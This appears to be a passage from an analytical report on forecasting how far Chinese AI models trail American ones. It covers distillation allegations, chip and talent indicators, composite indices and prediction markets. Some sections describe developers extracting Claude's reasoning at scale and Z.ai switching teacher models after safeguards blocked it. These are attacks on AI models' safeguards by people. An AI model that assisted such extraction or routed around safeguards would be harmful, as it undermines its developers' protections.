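In July, Moonshot denied creating K3 by distillation. China's commerce ministry says the agencies' accusations have no factual or legal basis and has threatened countermeasures, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Beijing also argues that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wants a monopoly, The Korea Times reports.

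Nobody has published server logs or training data that outsiders could check, but Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies each describe large-scale collection by several of the same companies, so the collection very probably happened. The companies probably also trained on what they collected, since they had little other reason to extract reasoning on that scale. Claims about how much this improved their models remain allegations. Moonshot could have used Claude's outputs and still be right that K3 is mainly its own work.

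### Does distillation explain the narrow gap?

Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The company has long supported export controls, and this explanation helps it defend them, because a short lag behind American models would otherwise suggest that the controls have failed.

Supporters of the claim cite Kimi K3 most often. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable to make it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's uneven skills fit the accusation. K3 is strong in coding but weak in cyberattacks. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would include few on that subject.

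But if gains spread between subjects as easily as Anthropic reports, blocked requests should not have left K3 so far behind in cyber. Any developer can also use public code to train a model to program, so K3 would have much the same strengths and weaknesses if Moonshot had trained it mostly on its own tasks.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is better evidence, because it is much stronger in cyber and its developer is accused of harvesting cyber skills. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to collect these skills from Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model. But Z.ai had also built its own security exercises from public data on software flaws, and that practice alone may have helped the model.

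Another argument is that K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. He published the result before Moonshot released the weights, so he had to test a hosted version. If Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude, Claude could have written some of those answers. K3 could also have picked up the name from the many Claude answers posted online.

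Fable probably contributed little to K3, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. That was long enough to use Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but probably too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The agencies say that Moonshot took significant Fable data for K3, but the only distillation case involving Fable that Anthropic reports was an attempt by Z.ai. Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus.

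Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers saw no evidence of the alleged theft, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Original work is visible in published weights, and DeepSeek's memory compression is a clear example. Copying alone also doesn't easily explain how a student model could overtake its alleged teacher. The blog post *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test on ten targets in which Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was better at finding and exploiting security flaws than Opus 4.6, its supposed teacher. The test was small, but the result suggests that Z.ai's own training contributed to the model's ability.

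The amount of distillation also does not match the results well. In Anthropic's February report, MiniMax had about 90 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet in April DeepSeek released the best Chinese model that CAISI had tested. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in the February report and about 190 million in the September report, while most estimates of the lag stayed between three and eight months. Better detection could account for part of that rise, and more distillation may have offset a growing shortage of chips. But if distillation were the main reason for the short lag, such an increase should probably have shortened it.

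Distillation has therefore probably saved Chinese developers time and money in the later stages of training, especially in coding and agent work. The evidence does not show that it explains most of the difference between the lag predicted from chip counts and the lag testers find. Lambert went further in his mid-2026 forecasts, calling distillation a help but "not a panacea" and expecting that new rules against it would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

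### The defences of autumn 2026

American developers had been sharing information about distillation since the spring. On 12 October Anthropic announced that distillers were obtaining 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning because of new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company limits how reasoning can move between accounts, blocks suspicious requests automatically and bans repeat offenders. It says it has turned away significant revenue as a result, The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports.

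OpenAI followed in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the new model. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

Chinese developers may have lost less than 99% of the benefit, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and it says that useful gains require fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. A 99% cut would still have left Alibaba with 1.5 million of its 151 million exchanges, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

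Developers can also switch to a different teacher model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences, and used GPT-6 Astra's outputs for Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The report relies on anonymous sources, and no public evidence confirms it. If it is true, K3.1 Pro achieved its short lag while one important source was still open, so the lag is weak evidence of how Chinese models will do without that source.

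Records of ordinary customers' conversations are harder to protect, because Chinese developers can buy them from other companies. Forecasters can track the defences through American companies' disclosures, but those companies choose what to publish. A more independent sign would be a change in how soon Chinese models gain skills that first appear in a new American model.

### A steady lag or overtaking

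There are two common views of where catch-up leads. On one, the follower depends on the leader's discoveries, so its lag settles at a steady length. On the other, the follower's own research eventually matures and it passes the leader. A simple formula covers both:

follower's gain per year = r + k × gap

Here r is the number of points the follower gains each year from its own research. The number k measures how easily it learns from the leader, and a wider gap leaves more to learn. If the leader gains g points a year, the gap settles where both improve equally fast:

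steady gap = (g − r) / k

Suppose the leader gains 14 ECI points a year, about the American rate since late 2024, and the follower gains 7 from its own research. If k is 1, the gap settles at 7 points, a lag of six months. If the follower's own research instead adds 16 points a year, it catches up. The table starts from a gap of 7 points and shows what happens when access to the leader's work narrows. The values of r and k are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

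| Access to the leader's work | Own research adds 7 points a year | Own research adds 16 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (k = 1) | Lag stays at 6 months | Level after 1.5 years |
| Half as useful (k = 0.5) | Lag of 8 months after a year, 12 eventually | Level after 2 years |
| Closed (k = 0) | Lag of 12 months after a year, then 6 more each year | Level after 3.5 years |

If the steady-lag view is right, closing access makes the lag grow, though by only a few months at first if the closure is partial. If the overtaking view is right, closing access delays parity but does not prevent it. Only a complete closure would show clearly within a year which view is right, and American developers cannot achieve one while they sell their models and Chinese developers share theirs.

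The lag has been fairly steady since early 2025, which fits the first view better. But under the formula, Chinese developers' shortage of chips should lower r and so widen the gap. Lambert earlier estimated that the gap between open and closed models had stayed at 6 to 18 months, longer than most measurements, and described analysts like himself as "bewildered" that it was not bigger. He still found the steadiness surprising in mid-2026. It suggests that learning from the leaders is very effective, or that Chinese developers' own research needs less computing power than outsiders assume.

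Lambert thinks Chinese developers keep pace on established benchmarks because they have abundant talent and enough computing power, and because they concentrate on those benchmarks slightly more than American developers do. But he expects the gap to grow, partly because closed developers can learn from how customers use their agents at work. He also thinks Chinese developers could run short of funding as soon as late 2026, which would show in their models three to nine months later.

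He gives open models a small chance of overtaking the leading labs. That would require either a scientific breakthrough that those labs did not learn about or a halt in progress at the frontier. Developers who publish their weights would find it hard to keep such a breakthrough to themselves, so a Chinese company that overtook the leaders might have to stop sharing its best models to stay ahead.

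The autumn defences against distillation could in principle show how much China's progress depends on American models, but Washington's rule on rented chips took effect only weeks later, so either could cause a longer lag in 2027. If Kyle Chan is right about which releases each one slows, weaker small updates in early 2027 would suggest that the distillation defences were the cause, while a late or disappointing flagship such as Kimi K4 would suggest the chip rule.

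## Papers, patents, talent, money and state plans as indicators

Research papers, patents, researchers' careers, investment and government targets change over years, so they could in principle show where Chinese AI is heading well before benchmarks do. In the years before DeepSeek R1, only the movement of researchers was a useful early sign, and it did not indicate timing.

Some of these indicators concern a country's ability to build more capable models, and others concern how widely its economy uses AI. A country can lead in one and trail in the other. American companies have the best models, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks the United States 24th for the share of people who use generative AI, at 28.3%.

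### Papers

Paper counts could predict capability because a published method may later go into a model, and because a country that publishes good papers has people who could build one. Stanford HAI counts English-language AI papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, using software to identify them from their titles and abstracts. It counts a paper with authors in two countries once for each country.

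China accounted for 17.8% of the 258,000 AI papers from 2024 and the United States for 7.3%. The country is unknown for another 39.3%, because the catalogue often lacks the authors' institutions. If those papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest, China's share is about 29% and the United States' about 12%. Only about 34,000 of the papers concern generative AI, so the totals are a poor measure of work on language models.

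The United States compares better with China on citations than on paper counts. The US share of citations (12.6%) is 1.7 times its share of papers, while China's (20.6%) is 1.2 times. American institutions contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2021 and 46 of those of 2024, while Chinese institutions contributed to 33 and 41.

Part of the American decline may be due to company secrecy. Companies contributed to 17 of the top 100 papers in 2021 and six in 2024, although they built more than 90% of the notable models of 2025. Companies also write about a quarter of American AI papers, compared with 18% of Chinese ones, so the American count falls more when companies stop publishing, and it could fall even while the American lead grows.

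Papers at the main conferences, such as ICLR and NeurIPS, are a more selective measure because reviewers reject most submissions. The Stanford Review, a student publication, reports that American papers at ICLR outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021 but only slightly in 2025. AI World reports that researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS.

### Patents

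Stanford HAI counted 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, of which 74.2% went to China and 12.1% to the United States. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) puts China's share at 60%, but that figure seems to cover all existing AI patents rather than one year's grants. The two sources may also define AI patents differently.

The usual measure of a patent's influence is how often later patents cite it. American patents received 51.9% of the citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, which helps the United States, but Chinese patents are also less likely to be cited at the same age. About ten years after publication, 44% of Chinese patents still have no citations, compared with 19% of American ones. Patents mostly cite others from their own country, so these figures partly reflect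 national citation habits.

Patents are unlikely to predict model capability. Stanford's examples include a Chinese method for dividing computing resources among online services and an American headset display, neither of which would make a language model much better. The security company Recorded Future more sensibly treats patents as a sign of how widely AI has spread, and finds China ahead in many industries.

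### Researchers

Talent affects capability most directly, because people design and train the models. Most studies identify researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS and look up where they studied and where they work. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still in the United States, 10 had moved to China and 3 had gone elsewhere.

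This shows that America kept most of its researchers, but the average doesn't reflect the importance of individuals. The ten who moved to China, 10% of the group, included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot there in 2023. Moonshot now makes the best Chinese model.

China has also become better at keeping its graduates. Researchers from China made up 29% of the NeurIPS sample in 2019 and nearly half in 2022. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites one half for 2025, so most of the rise had happened by 2022. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China now has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, but that count includes many whose work is unrelated to frontier models.

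In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an analysis of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers it could trace, 145 (53.5%) had worked only at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. A tighter American visa policy would therefore not have stopped DeepSeek from finding most of its staff. But the 80 researchers who had spent time at American institutions were the most cited group, so foreign training still mattered.

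American developers depend on Chinese graduates too. KrASIA cites an estimate that 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. If fewer come, the United States could lose ground without anyone leaving. Stanford HAI finds that the net inflow of AI authors and inventors to the United States fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025. But its data exclude people working in China, so they cannot be used to count the researchers who chose China instead.

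### Money

Investment could predict capability because it pays for chips and staff. According to Stanford HAI, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. In generative AI alone, the ratio was 110 to 1. These figures cover deals such as venture capital rounds, so they leave out what large companies like Alibaba and ByteDance spend from their own revenue.

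Private investment figures also miss much of the Chinese state's contribution. Government guidance funds, which mix public and private money, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) converts this to about $16.7 billion a year since 2013, but warns that the estimate defines AI companies very broadly and probably overlaps with the private figures. Even if all of it were added to the private figures, American companies would still have received about ten times as much as Chinese ones in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the US government's AI contracts and grants came to only $20.4 billion over the twelve years to 2024, so China probably leads in public money.

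The private investment ratio roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 12:1 to 23:1, while the lag showed no comparable change. A forecaster who expected the lag to follow investment within a year would have been wrong. The effect may still be coming, because it takes time to turn money into data centres and then models.

### Adoption

Adoption figures measure how widely AI is used. Wider use can also improve capability, because customers bring in revenue and, as Lambert argues about agents, developers learn from that use what to improve. But the link must be weak if the country with the best models ranks 24th in adoption.

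The Chinese figures are high but hard to compare with American ones. China's industry minister said that more than 30% of the country's larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, but many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and contain no AI. In the company survey that Stanford HAI uses, generative AI adoption grew fastest in China and Europe.

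Recorded Future expects the spread of AI to decide which country gains most from it, economically and politically, but could not tell which country was ahead. Adoption therefore deserves a lot of weight in forecasts of economic power, but very little in forecasts of the next Chinese model.

### What changed before DeepSeek R1

The best Chinese models were 14 months behind in spring 2024 and about four months behind in January 2025. An indicator that predicts capability should have changed before then.

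| Indicator | Before R1 |
|---|---|
| Chinese institutions' share of top NeurIPS researchers | 11% in 2019, 28% in 2022 |
| Chinese papers among the year's 100 most cited | 33 in 2021, 34 in 2023, 41 in 2024 |
| China's share of new AI patents | Under 20% in 2015, 74% in 2024 |
| Private investment in Chinese AI companies | About $10 billion a year in 2013–2023, $9.4 billion in 2024 |
| Central government research spending on AI | Falling until about 2023 |

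Chinese institutions more than doubled their share of AI researchers in the three years to 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. But OpenAI released GPT-4 soon afterwards, and China's lag grew to the longest Epoch AI has measured. A forecast of a shorter lag based on the 2022 figure would have looked wrong for about two years before proving right.

Patents rose steadily both when the lag grew and when it shrank, so a forecaster could not have used them to predict which would happen. The number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited barely increased until 2024, and citations take time to build up. Citations can follow capability. For example, DeepSeek researchers' median citation count rose from 249 to 681 in the year after R1's success, partly because others were citing DeepSeek's new work.

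Funding was a misleading indicator of China's AI progress before R1. Private investment in 2024 was slightly below its earlier average, and Recorded Future found signs that central research spending had been falling, probably because of the pandemic, although its information on Chinese budgets is incomplete. The state announced its large funding commitments around the time of R1's release or later. Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) for the AI industry in January 2025, and the government announced a fund of the same size in March.

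Analysts can also misread a changing indicator. Before the pandemic, MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* reported that the number of Chinese AI researchers had grown tenfold in a decade but that most lived abroad. The article presented this as a brain drain, but the growth was also a sign of how many people China was educating, and more of the next generation stayed in China.

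The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, made the most systematic attempt to turn such signs into warnings. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a "watchboard" that would track people, institutions and research to anticipate Chinese advances. Its starting list included Baidu, which had built a model with 260 billion parameters, and Alibaba, which had announced one with 10 trillion. Despite the size of these models, Chinese developers lagged behind GPT-4 for a long time. The list also could not include Moonshot, which did not exist yet. The researchers acknowledged that they might have overlooked an important development in a provincial lab.

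R1 is only one event, and any indicator that was rising beforehand would seem to have predicted it. The evidence is enough to distrust money and patents as early signs, but far from enough to show that talent is a reliable one.

### The 2017 plan as a forecast

In July 2017 China's State Council published an AI plan with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The wording below comes from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

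| Year | Goal for the technology | Goal for the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan |

The industry goals are the easiest to check. Xinhua quotes the industry minister as saying that the core industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan ($174 billion) in 2025, three times the goal for that year and above the goal for 2030. iChongqing's *China’s Core AI Industry To Top 1.2 Trillion Yuan In 2025* (2025) had reported the same figure in December as an estimate from an institute under the industry ministry. However, the Chinese Academy of Engineering expects the industry to reach 1.2 trillion yuan in 2026, after growth of nearly 30%. That would put 2025 at about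 920 billion, short of the 2030 goal. On either figure the industry is years ahead of plan, though its size depends on which companies officials count as "core".

The technology goals are vaguer. It is doubtful that China met the 2020 goal, at least for language models, since Chinese developers were still far behind GPT-4 three years after the deadline. But the plan's priorities for 2020 were fields such as "swarm intelligence", and it did not predict how important language models would become. The 2025 goal required only "some" technologies to lead the world, and China's open-weight models met it. The plan also called for initial AI regulations by 2025, which China has. By January 2025 its internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

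Whether China meets the 2030 goal will depend on how people define an innovation centre. The State Council's 2017 plan ranked China second in papers and patents. China now ranks first in both, so it could declare success while its best models still trail. The plan is also a weak test of foresight, because the government set the goals and then spent money to reach them. It is better evidence of what Chinese officials will fund and count than of when Chinese models will catch up.

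### Composite scores

Some analysts combine the indicators into one number. In October 2025 Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, gave the United States 68.1 points out of 100 and China 59.4. They scored both countries in seven areas, measuring each indicator against fixed upper and lower values, and added up the results with weights based partly on expert judgement. Dividing their published points by the weights shows how each country did in each area:

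| Area | Weight | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 57 | 52 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 74 | 56 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 86 | 67 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 60 | 58 |
| AI for science | 10% | 72 | 69 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 89 | 53 |
| Social impact | 10% | 41 | 70 |

Policy and governance accounts for 3.6 of the 8.7 points between the countries, more than technical performance does. Li and Yin score the United States higher partly because federal and state governments have taken more action on AI legislation. That may be good governance, but it is hard to see how it makes models more capable. Other weights give very different results from the same scores:

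| Weights | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 68.1 | 59.4 | 8.7 |
| All seven areas equal | 68.3 | 60.6 | 7.7 |
| Policy's weight moved to social impact | 63.4 | 61.1 | 2.3 |
| Technical performance only | 86.0 | 66.5 | 19.5 |
| Industry and social impact only, equally | 57.5 | 63.0 | −5.5 |

The United States leads in six of the seven areas, so it stays ahead of China under most weightings. China moves ahead when most of the weight goes to the spread of AI, but it is far behind when all of the weight goes to AI models.

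The scores are also sensitive to the data behind them. Li and Yin used Stanford's count of 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones in 2024. Stanford's newer AI Index counts 30 Chinese models for 2025 and calls that a decline from 2024, so the revised 2024 count must be more than twice the one Li and Yin used. Their index also seems to reward size, since no Chinese region scores above 40 but the country scores 59.4. None of these scores can be converted into months.

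In May 2025 Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and judged China unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030. It did not give a single overall score. The estimate of the gap came mainly from users' ratings of models, supported by benchmarks and expert opinion, so slower indicators such as papers and patents had little influence on it. The company also thought the gap was narrowing, but it widened later that year.

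The 2030 judgement rests on the slower indicators. Recorded Future compared the two countries on funding, regulation, talent, the spread of AI, model performance and computing power, and found that China did not clearly lead in any of them. The choice of categories affects this result, much as the choice of weights affects an index. Recorded Future thinks that Chinese governments spend more on AI than American ones, so China would have led in one category if it had counted public and private funding separately.

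The judgement also assumes that American development keeps its pace and present advantages. It allows for Chinese models to lead at times or in some fields, so a Chinese model topping a leaderboard for a few months in 2029 would not disprove it.

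## Expert judgement and forecasting platforms

Trend lines and chip counts leave out many factors that determine when a model appears, such as a delayed launch or a company's choice to keep its best model private. People can take these into account, and forecasting groups turn their opinions into probabilities that anyone can check later. These probabilities depend heavily on the wording of the question.

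### From a question to a number

A good forecasting question has an answer that people would agree on afterwards. The State of AI Report lists a forecast that a Chinese lab will make "a significant research breakthrough", but people could disagree about whether one has. Polymarket's question about whether a Chinese company will have the best model by 31 December 2026 is much more precise. It specifies Arena's overall text ranking, the score column, and a setting that switches off Arena's adjustment for the style of answers, and it lists eleven companies that count as Chinese.

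Even these terms are ambiguous about when a Chinese model must lead. One sentence allows it to win by leading at any point before the deadline, while another refers to scores at a single "check time". Suppose a Chinese model had a 3% chance of leading in any given month, independently of the other months. It would have a 3% chance of leading on one set day, but a 19% chance (1 − 0.97⁷) of leading at some point in seven months. Real leads tend to last, so the true difference would be smaller, but it could still affect forecasts more than any disagreement about Chinese AI.

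The word "frontier" causes similar trouble. On the platform Metaculus, 136 forecasters gave an 83% probability to *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (Metaculus, 2024) opened on 11 January 2024 and resolved as yes five weeks later. No Chinese model had matched GPT-4 by then, which was almost a year old, so "frontier" cannot have meant level with the best models.

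It can also be unclear who a model belongs to. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that in August Smaug-Agentic, which the American company Abacus.AI had adapted from Kimi K3, placed fifth on LiveBench's coding ranking, four places above Kimi K3 itself. Polymarket's wording requires a Chinese company to own the model, so such an adaptation would not count as Chinese. Kalshi, an American prediction market, has nine contracts on that coding ranking but none for Abacus.AI. If an unlisted company comes first, all nine pay nothing.

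Once the question is fixed, each forecaster gives an estimate and the group combines them. Sentinel, a small team that looks for early signs of global catastrophes, takes the geometric mean:

pooled estimate = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If two forecasters say 1% and 20%, the ordinary average is 10.5% and the geometric mean is 4.5%. The geometric mean gives more weight to low estimates. Applied to the same forecasters' chances that the event will not happen (99% and 80%), it gives 89%, so the two results add up to less than 100%. When forecasters roughly agree, the choice of average makes little difference. Estimates of 65%, 75% and 80% give 73% either way.

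Groups also need to keep their estimates current. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) shows that a forecast made on RAND's platform on 31 October 2024 expired after 30 days unless the forecaster renewed it. The question covered "the next 12 months", so each renewal referred to a slightly later period.

Forecasters should not be able to predict which way their group's estimate will move, because they could then move it at once. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12* (2025) asked forecasters to predict the crowd's estimate on another question, which was whether a Chinese frontier model, if there was one before 2027, would have been trained mainly on Chinese chips. The 84 forecasters, some possibly bots, gave a 44% chance that the estimate would be above 85% a week later. If the estimate was already near 85%, a crowd that had used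 the available information would be expected to give about that answer.

### Sentinel's two forecasts

Sentinel's team scans millions of news items a week with the help of language models, and its forecasters then attach probabilities to the events that seem important. Its members include a superforecaster from the company Good Judgment and a policy researcher at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI. They published two forecasts in 2026 that seem to be about the same thing:

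| | April 2026 | By mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Open-source, from any country | Chinese, open or closed |
| Level required | "Mythos-level capabilities" | ECI of 160 or higher |
| Forecast | 15 December 2026 on average | 73% by March 2027 |
| Range | 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028 | 65% to 80% |

A Sentinel reader asked whether the forecasters had pushed their estimate back from December to March. A Sentinel forecaster replied that the two estimates seemed consistent, and the reader then noticed that an average date and a 73% chance are different kinds of answer.

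If 15 December is the median date in the April forecast, and the forecasters left a 5% chance for dates after May 2028, the forecast implies a 60% to 70% chance by March 2027, depending on the shape of the distribution between those dates and on whether "by March" means the start or end of the month. If 15 December is instead the mean of a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the median is earlier and the probability for March is higher. Either way, the July forecast is at most slightly more optimistic than the April one.

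The ranges measure different things, so they cannot be compared in this way. The April range covers the dates the forecasters considered plausible, with a 5% chance on each side. If Sentinel followed its usual practice, the percentages in the July range are the lowest and highest individual estimates. They show how much the forecasters disagreed, and forecasters who agree closely can still be wrong.

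The April and July questions differ in which models count, but this matters less than it might seem because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Still, an American open-weight model could resolve only the April question, and a closed Chinese model could resolve only the July question.

The required level is a bigger problem, because "Mythos-level" could mean Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks, its general ability or its score on some index. The score is only approximate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, gives a figure of about 161, estimated by eye from Anthropic's own chart, and notes that Anthropic used internal benchmarks as well as public ones.

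The capability level represented by a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can change when Epoch AI refits the index. Sentinel called 160 "Fable-level" in July, but since the refit a Chinese model can pass that score while still 2.5 points behind Claude Fable 5, a gap of two to three months at recent Chinese rates of progress. Under the rules of Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, whoever settles the question can adjust the scores if their meaning changes. Sentinel's question has no such rule, and it also depends on Epoch AI having scored the right model in time.

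Sentinel made both forecasts before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which fell short of the threshold. The two Chinese trend lines fitted to the September data reach 160 in mid-October 2026 and around the end of January 2027, so the forecast of 73% by March looks reasonable and perhaps slightly low. The Sentinel forecaster cautioned that the trends would reach the threshold by default, but China might not physically have enough chips to stay on them. Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have reached the threshold.

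The April forecast was about five weeks later than the persistence forecast of 7 November. This difference is small for a two-year range, which suggests that the forecasters had no strong reason to expect the lag to change.

### What the markets say

Prediction markets combine forecasts through trading instead of a pooling formula. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 68 cents implies a chance of about 68%, as Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) explains. The price only approximates the probability because buyers and sellers quote different prices.

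In 2026 several markets and one open platform hosted questions on whether a Chinese model would lead Arena. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) covered only 13 November 2026 and has since closed. Kalshi's version, reproduced in Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*, requires a Chinese model to hold first place alone at some point before 2027.

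| What a Chinese model or company must do | Platform | Date of the odds (2026) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be first on 13 November 2026 | Good Judgment Open | 19 January | 10% |
| Have the top score by 31 December | Polymarket, 140 traders | 20 May | 8% |
| Be alone in first place before 2027 | Kalshi | 8 June | 12% |
| Have the top score by 31 December | Polymarket, 195 traders | 13 June | 6% to 8% |
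| Be the best on 31 December | Kalshi | 14 August | under 10% |

The last figure is an upper limit. On that day, four weeks after Kimi K3's release, Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic 66.2%, OpenAI 14.5% and xAI 9.4%, which left about 10% for all other companies, including Google and every Chinese company. On 13 October, 商傳媒 reported Polymarket's odds on which company would have the best model at the end of that month. Google had 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI under 1%, which left about 3% for all other companies combined.

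These odds are low but fit well with Sentinel's 73%, because Sentinel's target is fixed and the top score on a leaderboard is not.

The two June prices are less consistent. Kalshi ranks models by a column that allows ties for first place, and a model must be alone in first place to win. That model would also have the highest score, so anything that settled Kalshi's question as yes should settle Polymarket's as yes too. Kalshi's price should therefore have been lower, but it was 12%, against about 7% on Polymarket. A trader could have bought "no" on Kalshi for about 88 cents and "yes" on Polymarket for about 7 cents, and been sure of getting back at least a dollar. The profit would have been only around 5% before fees, after more than six months, which is probably why nobody made the trade.

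These prices are also weak evidence because little money has been traded. By 13 June, traders had traded $25,000 on Polymarket's question. More than half of the latest 25 trades were worth less than $10, and the largest was $164. By comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* mentions a $686,000 Polymarket question in January 2026 about how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week. Kalshi's market on the best AI at the end of the year had a volume of $8.7 million in August, so its prices are stronger evidence.

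Terms can also change between versions of a question. Polymarket's earlier market, Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, accepted a tie for the top score, but the December market does not. Plotting the two prices as one series would therefore mix different events.

Crowd forecasts can change quickly. In the month to 19 January, with the event still ten months away, forecasters on Good Judgment Open cut Google's chance by 12 points, raised OpenAI's by 11, and lowered the Chinese organisations' from 13% to 10%.

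Insiders could in principle make such markets much more accurate. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading hurts other traders but helps people who only want the information, because it moves the price towards the truth. However, Kalshi bans anyone with important non-public information about the outcome from trading. This excludes the people whose bets would be most useful, such as an engineer at Moonshot who knows when Kimi K4 will be ready.

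### Writing scenarios

A scenario sets out how events might unfold, usually without a probability. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes several ways China could get its own Mythos-level model. In one, Z.ai's GLM-6 is the last model of its strength that a Chinese company releases without close supervision, and Beijing starts checking new models for cyber capabilities before licensing them. In another, a senior official hints in August 2026 that developers should share breakthrough models with ministries and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent before releasing them.

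The second of these would undermine most of the forecasts above. China would have the capability, but there would be no open-weight release to settle Sentinel's April question, Epoch AI might have nothing to score, and Arena's users could not vote. A forecaster who had only extended the trend in public models could easily miss this possibility. Scenarios are good at exposing hidden assumptions, such as that capable models will be made public.

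Scenarios are a poor source of probabilities, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a scenario needs three steps, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 34% chance. A careful user would turn a single step, such as Beijing requiring approval before open release, into a forecasting question with a date.

### Forecasts from inside the industry

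At the Beijing summit on 10 January 2026, a moderator asked four Chinese researchers how likely it was that the leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), only Justin Lin of Alibaba gave a number. He called the question dangerous and talked about the American advantage in computing power. When the moderator pressed him, he said 20% and added that this was already very optimistic. News reports changed the figure slightly. eWeek, for example, reported that several researchers put the chance at less than 20%.

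Yao Shunyu of Tencent answered the same question with "quite high". People attach different probabilities to that phrase, so his estimate may be far from Lin's 20% or fairly close to it. Yao also named conditions, including progress in the machines that make advanced chips and more researchers willing to take risks. Earlier, when the moderator asked which single company was most likely to lead a new approach to AI in 2027, Yao picked OpenAI. Neither probability estimate can be settled before January 2029, and nobody on the panel defined "leading".

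Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, gave no probability. In his talk that day, he warned that open releases made Chinese developers feel good while the gap might still be widening, because the American companies kept most of their models closed.

Tang sounded more confident in late June. Musk wrote on X that a Chinese model in the class of Claude Fable 5 would come "Probably Q1", meaning early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have* (2026) presents this as a forecast that the model would arrive before the new year. Tang named no date, so the widely repeated "late 2026" is the press's interpretation. He was also referring to Fable 5, not Mythos Preview.

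Both remarks can be right, because Chinese developers could soon match a particular American model from June while falling further behind the models American companies had finished but not released.

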